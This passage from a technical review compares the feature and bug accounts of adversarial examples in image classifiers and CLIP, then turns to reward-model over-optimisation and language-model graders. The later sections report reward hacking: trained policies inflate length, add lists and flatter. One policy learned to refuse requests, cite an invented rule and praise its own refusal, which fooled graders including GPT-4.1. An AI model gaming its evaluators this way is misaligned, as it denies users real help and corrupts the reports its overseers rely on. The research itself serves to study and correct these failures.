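The scores suggest otherwise, since only 9.6% of successful attacks on the network trained on filtered images scored below 0.10 at that budget, so most also affected the other networks. Crawford and colleagues then used this network as a filter to make a second dataset. If it had learned robust features, the new images should have looked like their labels. But most looked like the pictures they started from, as images filtered through an ordinary network do.

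They conclude that the robust set still contains non-robust features because the two kinds are entangled. A picture that clearly shows a dog also shows the texture of its nose, and nothing in ordinary training favors the dog's shape over that texture. This supports Springer and colleagues' idea but weakens their test, which assumed that filtered images contain only robust features.

Li and colleagues found the same weakness with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks than PGD alone. At 4/255, a supervised network trained on a set filtered through a network robust to $L_\infty$ attacks kept 3.52% accuracy, and a contrastive one kept 0.23%. They conclude instead that the vulnerability comes partly from the model, so no choice of data will remove it. In a side experiment that supports this, adding random flips, crops and colour changes to training on a single robust set raised accuracy under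 an $L_2$ attack from 8.2% to 20.8%. The images that went into the filter were the same, so the way a network learns from them also matters.

### Errors that similar networks share

Crawford and colleagues openly assume that a perturbation which shifts the outputs of a group of similar networks has changed predictive features of the data, and the score depends on this assumption. They add that the assumption may not hold for some architectures and datasets, and that bugs and features probably lie on a continuum. If similar networks share an error for some other reason, the score will count that error as a feature.

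This can happen in known ways. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries and found them close together in arbitrary directions, not only in the directions that attacks take. A perturbation that crosses one boundary may then cross the others, whatever it contains. Superposition can also make attacks transfer without predicting the target class. The numerator of the score cannot detect this, because it measures how far the group's answer moved but not which class it moved toward. An attack that leaves the four networks undecided, or makes them choose a third class, can score as high as one that makes them classify the image as a cat.

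The score can also be wrong in the opposite direction. Springer and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary networks learn partly different fragments. If the attacked network uses a predictive fragment that the other four did not learn, an attack on it looks like a bug. The percentages are therefore not firm upper or lower limits. It would help to sort ordinary PGD examples by score and train a new network on each group. Crawford and colleagues compared only the two extremes, PGD attacks and attacks designed not to transfer.

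Researchers can also look for errors shared by classifiers that work very differently. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) made adversarial images by attacking a neural network, then tested them on simpler classifiers, such as decision trees, that received only a hand-designed summary of the edge directions in each image. The simpler classifiers' accuracy fell by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value.

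This is weak evidence of shared features. Four of the classifiers were poor, with 23% to 41% accuracy in cross-validation, and the attack was untargeted. On all four, the one-step fast gradient sign method did more damage than PGD, although PGD is usually the stronger attack. The one-step method changes every pixel value by the full budget, so general damage to the edges could explain the result.

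Human judgments are a more independent reference. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that one adversarially trained classifier labelled, say, "lion" and another "race car". Sixty participants chose between the two labels, with ten judging each of the 1,008 pictures. Each of the four classifiers agreed with participants on between 48.6% and 51.3% of the pictures made with it. The average had to be 50%, since the two classifiers always disagreed and every answer matched exactly one of them. But no classifier stood out from the rest, as one with human-like categories would have.

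On pictures made to cause disagreement between two other classifiers, agreement with people rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%, so much of the error was specific to the classifiers the search had targeted. The rest does not look like one mistake that all such networks make. Seventeen further robust classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time and with one another 67.2% of the time, whereas participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. If the classifiers shared a mistaken rule, they should have agreed with one another more than with people. These pictures had no pixel budget and often looked strange, so the figures don't apply to small perturbations of photographs. They do show that a search can find errors specific to one network even after adversarial training and even when a generator restricts the search to picture-like inputs.

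### Whether the feature account has won

At 1/255, plain PGD, with no extra term in its loss, fooled the network mostly through changes that had little effect on four near-identical networks. This counts against reading the relabelling test as proof that adversarial examples are features. Nakkiran's experiment did need an extra loss term to produce pure bugs, which could suggest that ordinary attacks rarely find them, but the PGD result counts against that too.

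At the standard budget of 8/255, the verdict fairly describes what PGD's perturbations contain, provided that the errors networks share come mostly from predictive patterns. It is less convincing as an explanation of why networks are fragile. Sharpness-aware training removed most of the low-scoring attacks at 1/255, but the network was still only 7.5% accurate at 3/255. Since Nakkiran's attack needed only bugs, either non-robust features or bugs alone are enough to fool an ordinary network.

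## Since 2019: images made by searching from noise

A search that starts from noise, with no limit on how much it can change the image, can end anywhere the classifier gives a high score, whereas a search that starts from a photograph and can change it only slightly produces an image that is still mostly that photograph.

On the feature account, an image grown from noise towards "cat" should contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats, whether or not people can see them. Separately trained networks should tend to classify it as a cat too, and a new network trained on many such images should learn something about real cats. On the off-manifold account, the search finds inputs that one network happens to score highly as "cat". Other networks should mostly classify them differently, and a new network trained on them should learn nothing useful. Under both accounts, searching against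 an ordinary network should produce static or other unrecognisable images, as Nguyen and colleagues found in 2014, so we can't tell which account is right from how the images look.

### How CLIP scores an image against a text

Much of the recent work searches against CLIP, whose two networks turn images and texts into vectors of the same length, often 512 numbers. CLIP has no fixed list of classes. It learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Training compares every image in a batch of $N$ pairs with every caption, and CLIP has to match each image to its own caption and each caption to its own image (*Generative Models*, 2026).

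The score is the cosine of the angle between the image vector $f(x)$ and the text vector $u$:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{f(x) \cdot u}{\|f(x)\|\,\|u\|}$$

To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and chooses the caption with the highest score.

CLIP is trained by comparing real images with real captions, so it is not directly trained to give static a low score for "a photo of a cat". A search can also reach high scores without moving far from a photograph. In *FuseDream* (2021), a single gradient step produced an image almost identical to the original but with a much higher score for the chosen text. A search that started from an image of a dog and aimed for a cat raised the score, but the image still showed a dog.

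### Recognisable objects from adversarially trained classifiers

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used PGD to search for images that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 would assign to a chosen class. The resulting images showed recognisable objects, although the network had been trained only to classify and was just 45% accurate on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

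On ImageNet, the images had an Inception Score of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. This score rises when another trained network classifies the images confidently. The images did much worse on a measure that compares the statistics of generated and real images, scoring 36.0 to BigGAN's 7.4 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the images are essentially adversarial examples, which transfer to the network that computes the Inception Score.

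For each class, Santurkar and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the photographs and started the search from a random image drawn from it, rather than from white noise. Such an image already has colours and a blurred layout typical of the class, so not everything in the final picture came from the classifier.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas and Bordt, 2023) attributes the recognisable results to the direction of the gradient. The gradient points mostly in directions where the output changes quickly. If a network is much less sensitive to changes that move an image off the data manifold than to changes along it, the gradient lies roughly along the manifold, and each step changes the image in a way that photographs also differ from one another. Under the feature account, adversarial training instead removes the hidden patterns, so only visible ones can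 raise the score.

CLIP shows the same contrast. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) starts from a noisy grey image and searches for one that CLIP matches to a given text. The search produced clearly recognisable features of what the text described when it used adversarially trained versions of CLIP, but mainly noise when it used ordinary versions.

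### Searching at every resolution at once

If searching against an ordinary network produces static, the network may have learned nothing people would recognise, or a search over single pixels may fail to reveal what it has learned. One way to find out is to change the search while keeping the network fixed. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) starts from random noise and scores copies of the image after shifting them, recolouring them or adding noise. A picture of a bird still shows a bird after these changes, but a pattern that depends on exact pixel values may no longer score well.

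Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, also changed the variables of the search. They write the image as a sum of components $P_r$, each $r$ pixels wide and high, with $r$ running from 1 to 224:

$$I = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\tanh\left(\sum_{r} \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\right)$$

The tanh function keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. The search adjusts all the components together for 100 steps, using 32 shifted and noisy copies of the image and three ordinary CLIP models. It produced recognisable pictures of a volcanic eruption in Iceland and of Cambridge on a winter night.

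When Fort and Whitaker searched over pixels directly, they got noise-like patterns. Adding the altered copies and the extra models gave some structure, but only the multi-resolution version gave coherent pictures. A single CLIP model was enough, though some models worked badly for no obvious reason.

The method works by taking larger steps along broad patterns than along fine ones. Suppose that resizing copies each value of a component over a block of pixels. A value in the 56 × 56 component then controls 16 pixels, and its gradient is the sum of theirs. If all 16 pixels should get brighter by the same amount, the step is 16 times as large as in a search over single pixels. For the 1 × 1 component, which sets the overall brightness, it is 50,176 times as large. A pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel cancels in these sums, so its steps don't get larger.

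Fort and Whitaker note that the power in their images falls with the square of the spatial frequency, as it does in natural photographs. This spectrum could come largely from their method. A pattern that repeats $k$ times across the image can pass only through components finer than about $k$. Adding up the gains of those components gives an amplitude roughly proportional to $1/k$, and so a power roughly proportional to $1/k^2$, even if the gradient is equally strong at all frequencies.

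The search method contains no information about volcanoes, so ordinary CLIP models must already have learned large-scale visual features that people recognise, alongside whatever makes them score static highly. If a search against a network produces static, that is therefore poor evidence that the network has learned only patterns people can't see.

Even recognisable features can mislead a search. Fort and Whitaker had to subtract a score for the text "Optical Character Recognition" because CLIP otherwise gave higher scores to pictures with the requested content spelled out. Images with a word written on them often do match captions about that word, so this shortcut is a real and visible feature of the data.

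### The set of images a network assigns to a class

Fort and Whitaker picture the images that match one text as a region containing both interpretable pictures and noise. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli tried to measure such regions in March 2026. For a class $c$ and an image with $D$ pixel values, they study the set

$$S_c = \{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) \ge 0.9\}$$

which they call the network's perceptual manifold for that class. To collect images from it, they repeat their gradient ascent from random pixels many times, and stop each run as soon as the probability reaches the threshold, which was 0.8 for ImageNet. They collected up to a million images per class and estimated the dimension of the collection in two ways.

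The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_i$ of the images along their principal directions:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in any others, the ratio is 10. If one of those ten directions has nine times the variance of each of the other nine, the ratio is 3.6.

The second estimate uses the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each image to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours in the collection. For points on a $d$-dimensional surface, the probability that $r_2/r_1$ is at most $\mu$ is $1 - \mu^{-d}$. The median ratio therefore falls from 1.26 in three dimensions to 1.03 in 24, where the two neighbours are almost equally distant. Fitting this formula to the observed ratios gives $d$. The number of images needed grows exponentially with the dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues treat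 high values as lower bounds.

| Network | Pixel values per image | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 |
| Standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 |
| CLIP, ordinary descriptions | 150,528 | over 135,000 |
| CLIP, a string of random letters | 150,528 | over 135,000 |

Natural photographs of one class have a participation ratio of roughly 10 to 20. The neighbour method gives about 24 for CIFAR-10 photographs and about 150 for the most robust networks.

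Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the dimension fell as accuracy under attack rose. Nearly all the collected images looked like noise. However, for a network that withstood attacks on 71% of test images, single samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, and these classes had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. For a network that withstood attacks on 43%, the ratios ran from 1,397 to 3,016 and no sample was recognisable. Even for the most robust networks, the main directions in which the samples varied matched those of photographs only slightly better than random directions would.

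### Why a high-dimensional region would be close to everything

Salvatore and colleagues use these figures to explain adversarial examples. If the region for "cat" extends in almost every direction, a photograph of a dog can't be far from it. They model the region as a filled $d$-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre and derive the average squared distance to it from a random image:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{dist}^2] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \left(\max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}\right)^2$$

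The squared difference between two random pixel values averages 1/6, so each of the $D-d$ directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent contributes 1/6 on average. The second term applies only if $R$, the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's semi-axes, is too short to reach the image in the other $d$ directions.

For CIFAR-10 and a wide enough ellipsoid, the distance from a typical random image to the network's region is 1.4 when $d = 3{,}060$, 21.7 when $d = 250$ and 22.6 when $d = 20$. The usual attack budget of 8/255 allows an $L_2$ change of up to 1.74, so on this model a typical random image is within that distance of an ordinary network's region ($d = 3{,}060$).

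The figure of 2 depends on a generous assumption about width. A ball whose points vary as much per pixel as random noise has a radius of about 16, which adds 44 to the squared distance.

In the experiments, the average squared distance from the starting noise was close to zero for the highest-dimensional regions and about 600 for the lowest. The formula correctly predicts larger distances for lower-dimensional regions, but its maximum is $D/6$, or 512. The searches did not necessarily find the nearest point, and they tended to push pixel values to extremes. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter than distances from noise, and the two were strongly correlated.

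An image can also be much closer to an error than to a region, because an attack only has to change the label, while entering the region takes 90% confidence in one particular class. The network with 71% robust accuracy still fails on 29% of test images within the budget, although by the formula a 250-dimensional region would be more than ten times further away.

### How much of the dimension comes from the starting noise

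Against an ordinary network, each run stops after moving a very short distance, so the final image is the starting noise plus a small change. The starting noise varies equally in all $D = 3{,}072$ directions. For $N$ images of pure noise, the expected participation ratio is about $D/(1 + D/N)$, which is 3,063 for a million images. Salvatore and colleagues would have obtained almost the same figure as their 3,060 by measuring the starting noise alone. At ImageNet's size, a million noise images would give about 130,800, and the measured figure for the ResNet-50 was just over 130,000.

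Different starting images should therefore give very different participation ratios. Images of a single colour vary in only three directions, so short searches from them would give a ratio near 3. Short searches from photographs would give about the same ratio as the photographs themselves. The result for the nonsense prompt also fits this explanation, since CLIP searches for real and nonsense texts began from the same kind of noise.

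The estimate for an ordinary network is therefore weak evidence about the dimension of its region. The short searches are better evidence that something is wrong, because a tiny change to almost any image of static makes the network classify it as a cat with high confidence.

The starting noise cannot explain the low figures for robust networks. Two unrelated noise images are an average squared distance of 512 apart, and the longest searches moved further than that. But the reported correlations are less surprising, because the further a search has to move, the less of the noise's high dimension may survive. Estimated dimension would then tend to fall as distance increases, even if the regions had the same shape. Adversarial training lengthens the search, which could also produce the correlation with robustness.

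The comparison with people has a similar problem, because photographs of cats are only some of the images that people would call cats. A cat photograph with faint random noise added still shows a cat, and the noise can vary in all 3,072 directions. So the region of images that people would call cats also has, strictly speaking, all 3,072 dimensions.

A high dimension also does not imply a large volume, which the claim of "exponentially many" misclassified images requires. A cube with sides of 0.1 has full dimension but fills only $10^{-3072}$ of the space of CIFAR-10 images.

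The set of images that CLIP maps to one exact direction generally has at least 150,017 dimensions, because an image has 150,528 pixel values and the direction of CLIP's 512-number output vector has only 511 degrees of freedom. This follows from the number of inputs and outputs alone, so it would hold even for an encoder that agreed with people about every photograph.

### An estimate that does not use the noise

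An earlier method estimates the dimension of a class region without measuring the spread of the final images. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, took a CIFAR-10 training image, chose $d$ random directions through it, and searched only the slice spanned by those directions for an image of a different class. They raised $d$ until the search reliably reached a probability of 50% for that class. A plane and a line in three-dimensional space usually meet, because their dimensions add up to three. By the same reasoning, if a slice of $d$ dimensions is just large enough to hit the class region, the region has about $3{,}072 - d$ dimensions.

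For an ordinary ResNet, every class region had more than 3,000 dimensions, so fewer than 72 random directions were enough for a search to reach the region. The choice of starting images had no effect. These results support the high figure for ordinary networks, but they measure how easily a search reaches the region when distance is not limited.

It still doesn't show that the network's rule is arbitrary. A linear classifier accepts everything on one side of a flat boundary, and almost any line crosses that boundary somewhere. The method would therefore assign a linear classifier about 3,071 dimensions even if its weights followed a real pattern in the data.

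The trends also differ from those found in 2026. Fort and colleagues found higher dimensions in wider networks, in networks trained on more data, and in networks that were more robust to random noise and common corruptions, such as those in CIFAR-10-C. Salvatore and colleagues found lower dimensions in networks that withstood attacks. Robustness to noise and corruptions is different from robustness to attacks, so both results may be right, but a low dimension can't be a general sign of a good classifier.

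One of the 2022 results helps separate the two accounts. When Fort and colleagues averaged the outputs of several networks, the search needed more directions, and for small groups the number grew roughly in proportion to group size. A simple model in which each network adds its own independent restrictions fit the results well. If the networks had responded to the same features, adding another network would have changed little. Much of what an unlimited search finds in one network therefore seems specific to that network, as the off-manifold account predicts.

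### Training new networks on perturbed noise

The relabelling test can also start from noise. In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) perturbed natural images and uniform-noise images towards chosen classes, then trained new networks on each set. The table gives the networks' accuracy on ordinary test images for $L_2$ perturbations.

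| Dataset | Natural images, random targets | Natural images, fixed targets | Noise, random targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 27.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 10.2% |

On CIFAR-10, a new network trained on noise with added perturbations learned nothing it could use on photographs. Other kinds of perturbation gave the same result, with accuracies of 9.7% and 9.9%. On the two simpler datasets, the new networks did learn something from the perturbed noise.

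Kumano and colleagues suggest that the CIFAR-10 network may have been unable to extract features from noise that also work on photographs, so the failure doesn't prove that the features were absent. They also show mathematically why a perturbation might carry class information wherever it starts. For a network with one hidden layer and nearly orthogonal training examples $x_k$ with labels $y_k = \pm 1$, the decision boundary is linear, and the best perturbation towards the positive class is

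$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k}{\left\|\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k\right\|}$$

where the $\lambda_k$ are positive weights. The perturbation adds training examples of the target class and subtracts those of the other.

However, this kind of information need not generalise. In one experiment, Kumano and colleagues trained the first network on random points with random labels. They then trained a second network on 10,000 perturbed noise images with 10,000 values each, and it gave 99% of the random points their original labels. The perturbations therefore carried labels that the first network could only have memorised. Accuracy on new photographs is a better test of generalisation, because memorising chance patterns in the training data doesn't help there.

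A network can still learn about photographs from images made from noise, since training on the noise-started version of Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust set gave 45.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their search had to reproduce a photograph's whole list of activations, while Kumano and colleagues searched only for a high class score. That goal constrains the image far less, and apparently a search can reach it without including much that is typical of the class.

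For unlimited search towards a single score, the evidence therefore favours the off-manifold account, mainly because of the averaged networks and the CIFAR-10 result from noise. The dimension estimates add less support than their size suggests. Salvatore and colleagues argue that the feature account says only that robust networks ignore certain features, so it cannot explain why these networks have smaller regions in every respect. But if a network ignores hidden patterns, the search has to make larger, more visible changes, which would also lower the estimated dimension.

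None of this refutes the relabelling test, which concerns small changes to photographs. When Kumano and colleagues trained a new CIFAR-10 network on perturbed photographs with fixed targets, it reached 42.8% accuracy, close to the 43.7% of 2019. A nearby "cat" region may explain why a small change to a photograph of a dog is enough to make a classifier answer "cat", but it does not explain why training on thousands of such changes teaches a new network to recognise real cats. A classifier's output can be arbitrary for most possible images and still depend, near photographs, on patterns that predict the label.

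## Since 2022: reward models and language-model judges under search

Developers often try to improve a language model's answers by training it against a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. This is a search against a frozen network with no perturbation budget, like the search from noise, but it starts from fluent text.

### Reward models and two ways to search against them

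A reward model $r$ learns from comparisons. A person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts $r$ to predict these choices under the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\right)}}$$

If one answer scores 1 higher than the other, the model predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time. A lead of 3 raises this to 95%. Only the difference between two scores for the same prompt matters.

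The simplest search is best-of-$n$ selection, which samples $n$ answers from the language model and keeps the one that scores highest. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model's own weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The model under training is called the policy, $\pi$, and the usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

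where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The second term is a penalty for moving away from it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own answers, in units called nats. Best-of-$n$ selection has a divergence of about $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 10 nats for 60,000. Reinforcement learning can reach hundreds.

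A general-purpose language model can also serve as the judge. It receives the answer together with grading instructions and outputs a grade.

### Which of the image tests work on text

The formal definition of a non-robust feature doesn't carry over to text, because text has no obvious norm under which all small changes are harmless. A photograph keeps its label when every pixel value changes by two brightness levels, but adding the word "not" can make a correct answer wrong. A workable substitute is to call a pattern non-robust if it helps predict which answer people prefer in ordinary comparisons but doesn't improve an answer when a search adds it. Length is the standard example, because informative answers tend to be long but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.

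Researchers can often name and count patterns in text, which is an advantage over patterns in pixels. For example, they can test whether lists predict preference on their own by checking whether lists are more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones, or equally common in both.

The transfer and ensemble-agreement tests apply to reward models with the same predictions as for images, because several reward models can score the same answer. The KL penalty replaces confining the search to typical inputs.

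A relabelling test could also take the worse answer in each ordinary comparison, search for a version that the reward model scores above the better answer, and label that version "preferred". A new reward model trained on these pairs should do worse than chance on ordinary comparisons, unless the search had added patterns that really predict preference. The main studies of reward models have not tried this, so the best evidence for the feature account from image classifiers has no counterpart in text.

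At the smallest budgets, PGD fooled image networks mostly through bugs, but this result probably does not carry over to best-of-16 selection against a reward model. PGD adjusts thousands of pixel values together along a gradient. Best-of-16 can only choose among sixteen fluent answers, so it has much less opportunity to exploit the reward model's peculiarities.

### How over-optimisation grows with search

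To measure over-optimisation, researchers need the true quality of very many answers, which is expensive to get from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then searched against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

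The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the curves were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more search.

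Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants to different causes. If the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, search selects for both. When the two are normally distributed with equal variance, true quality rises half as much as the proxy score and never falls. A pattern that accompanies quality without causing it has a similar effect. They attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the proxy rewards length without limit and the policy writes answers far longer than any in that data.

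This example fits both accounts, because length is a real feature of the data and the error appears only where no data constrained the proxy. But another proxy trained on the same comparisons would probably extrapolate in the same direction, so the failure should transfer.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length was evidently not the only pattern involved.

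A more recent result concerns how much search a given number of comparisons can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that with $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Letting $K$ grow faster than the logarithm of $M$ therefore brings no further benefit. In their experiments, $M$ ranged from 600 to 300,000. That 500-fold increase raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The best gold score followed this square root closely ($R^2 = 0.992$), although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (0.990).

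Their model treats the quality of each answer as an independent random draw, so comparisons give no information about answers outside the dataset. This resembles an extreme version of the off-manifold account. The ideal proxy in the model gives every unfamiliar answer an average score, and the true reward levels off under further search without falling. Missing information alone therefore doesn't explain the fall that Gao and colleagues measured, which also requires the proxy to give some unfamiliar answers scores that are too high.

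### Retraining the reward model as the policy moves

If search fools a reward model by reaching unfamiliar answers, collecting new comparisons of those answers should help. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the total distance into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tried four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a 410-million-parameter policy and a larger reward model as the gold standard.

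In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergence. The improvement slowed after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained under every design tested. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one, except when the reward models were larger. A policy that continued from an over-optimised predecessor often failed to recover, so restarting from the original model each round was safer.

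This is a better outcome than Nguyen and colleagues had on MNIST, where fifteen rounds of retraining on fooling images left the network as easy to fool as before. But it doesn't favour either account, because the gold model is right by definition in this setup. It penalises padded answers as reliably as strange ones, so new comparisons correct both kinds of error. Human labellers who like long answers would correct the reward model's errors on strange answers but reinforce its preference for padding.

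New labels are expensive, so Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update part of the reward model during training without them. They use the policy's internal activations and treat the reward model's own highest- and lowest-scoring answers as new comparisons. This raised the win rate on a standard dialogue benchmark by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points, and by 2.9 to 6.1 points after a correction for length. But if the reward model gives a bad answer the highest score, this procedure labels that answer "preferred", so it cannot correct the error directly.

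### Errors that reward models share

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues in effect ran a transfer test. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, and fine-tuned each five times. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

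Search made the reward models' scores diverge. When one reward model picked the best of $n$ answers, the others gave that answer a lower score than it did, and the gap was much larger for those built on a different pretrained model. Two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different answers from the same 16 more than half the time. Much of what the search found was therefore specific to one reward model, or to models with the same pretraining.

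Averaging several reward models should cancel errors of this kind. On a summarisation task, best-of-$n$ selection beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single large reward model, 87.3% with the average of five reward models that had the same pretraining, and 90% with the average of five that had different pretraining. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less computation because their members share a backbone, but the summarisation results suggest that such members would also share more of their errors.

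Averaging models' scores reduces only the errors they don't share. Suppose each model's error has a shared part and an independent private part, each with a variance of 1. The total variance is 2 for one model and 1.2 for the average of five, and it never drops below 1. Because the private errors tend to cancel, a search against the average gains little from them and moves towards the shared ones.

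Eisenstein and colleagues saw this in reinforcement learning, which moved the policy much further than best-of-$n$ selection did. They identified five changes in the policies' answers that ensembles did not prevent:

- Summaries became about twice as long, and the longest passage copied from the source also doubled. Preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones and copied only slightly more.
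- When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.
- The share of assistant answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%. In the data it was about 8% among preferred and rejected answers alike.

The feature account explains length and copying well, since both predict preference and the search exaggerated them. It also explains the short summaries, because a summary with fewer details has fewer that can be wrong. The judge's scores for those summaries were hardly mistaken, but they measured only one of the qualities people want from a summary.

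Lists are harder to explain this way because they did not predict preferences on their own in the data. They may help on some prompts and hurt on others, so that the effects cancel overall, or the reward models may have learned the association during pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from their training data. If so, agreement among judges doesn't prove that a pattern is predictive. Shared extrapolation and superposition similarly weaken the argument from transfer between image classifiers.

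Evaluators can also share the errors of the reward model being optimised. A larger reward model trained on the same comparisons detected less over-optimisation than a general language model that had never seen them. A developer who checks a policy with a second reward model trained on the same data will therefore probably miss some of the over-optimisation.

Flattery and excessive length seem to be related. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trained detectors for flattery, excessive length and the gaming of code tests. Detectors transferred between flattery and length with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Transfer to or from code gaming was weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62. Training against flattery also cut the average answer from 347 tokens to 178, although it did not target length. Perhaps flattery and length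 both make an answer look more helpful than it is.

### Why reinforcement learning favours general flaws

The errors that appear in trained policies also depend on how the search works. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a policy trained against an automatic checker that wrongly accepted certain answers. The policy adopted a wrong answer more when that answer worked on more prompts. This effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the network. When the checker's flaw worked on every prompt, the separate copies kept 95.9% accuracy, while the shared network's accuracy collapsed.

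A policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that exploits a flaw on one prompt makes the same exploit more likely on others. A flaw that works on only one prompt isn't reinforced in this way. Length, lists and flattery raise scores on almost every prompt, so reinforcement learning would find them first even if most of a reward model's errors were isolated quirks. The patterns in trained policies are therefore poor evidence of what share of a reward model's errors are features rather than isolated quirks.

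### Language-model graders

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with language models as graders. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b was the gold standard and labelled the training data for smaller graders with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these graders gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold model.

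After training, the graders with and without reasoning agreed about equally with the gold model on a fixed set of answers, but they gave very different results under search. With the graders that didn't reason, policy training followed the familiar pattern, in which the grader's score kept rising while the gold score eventually fell. Policies trained against the reasoning graders reached very high gold scores.

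Those scores did not reflect good answers. One small policy had learned to refuse the request, cite an invented rule as the reason and praise its own refusal. The same strategy worked on GPT-4.1, the grader in a public benchmark not used in the training. On the benchmark's creative-writing prompts, the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above much stronger models.

The success against gpt-oss-120b is weak evidence of transfer, because the smaller grader had learned to imitate that model's reasoning. The success against GPT-4.1 is better evidence, because a search against a 4-billion-parameter grader found a weakness in a larger model trained differently. A feature could explain this shared weakness. Justified refusals of harmful requests deserve high grades, so a grader may have learned to reward the form of a justified refusal without checking the justification.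 But Liu and colleagues did not measure how well this form predicts quality in ordinary answers, and the graders might also share the weakness because their instructions are similar.

Simpler manipulations also work. Earlier studies found that swapping the order of two answers, or adding a short stock phrase to an answer, can change a language-model grader's verdict.

### Searching for answers that other reward models dispute

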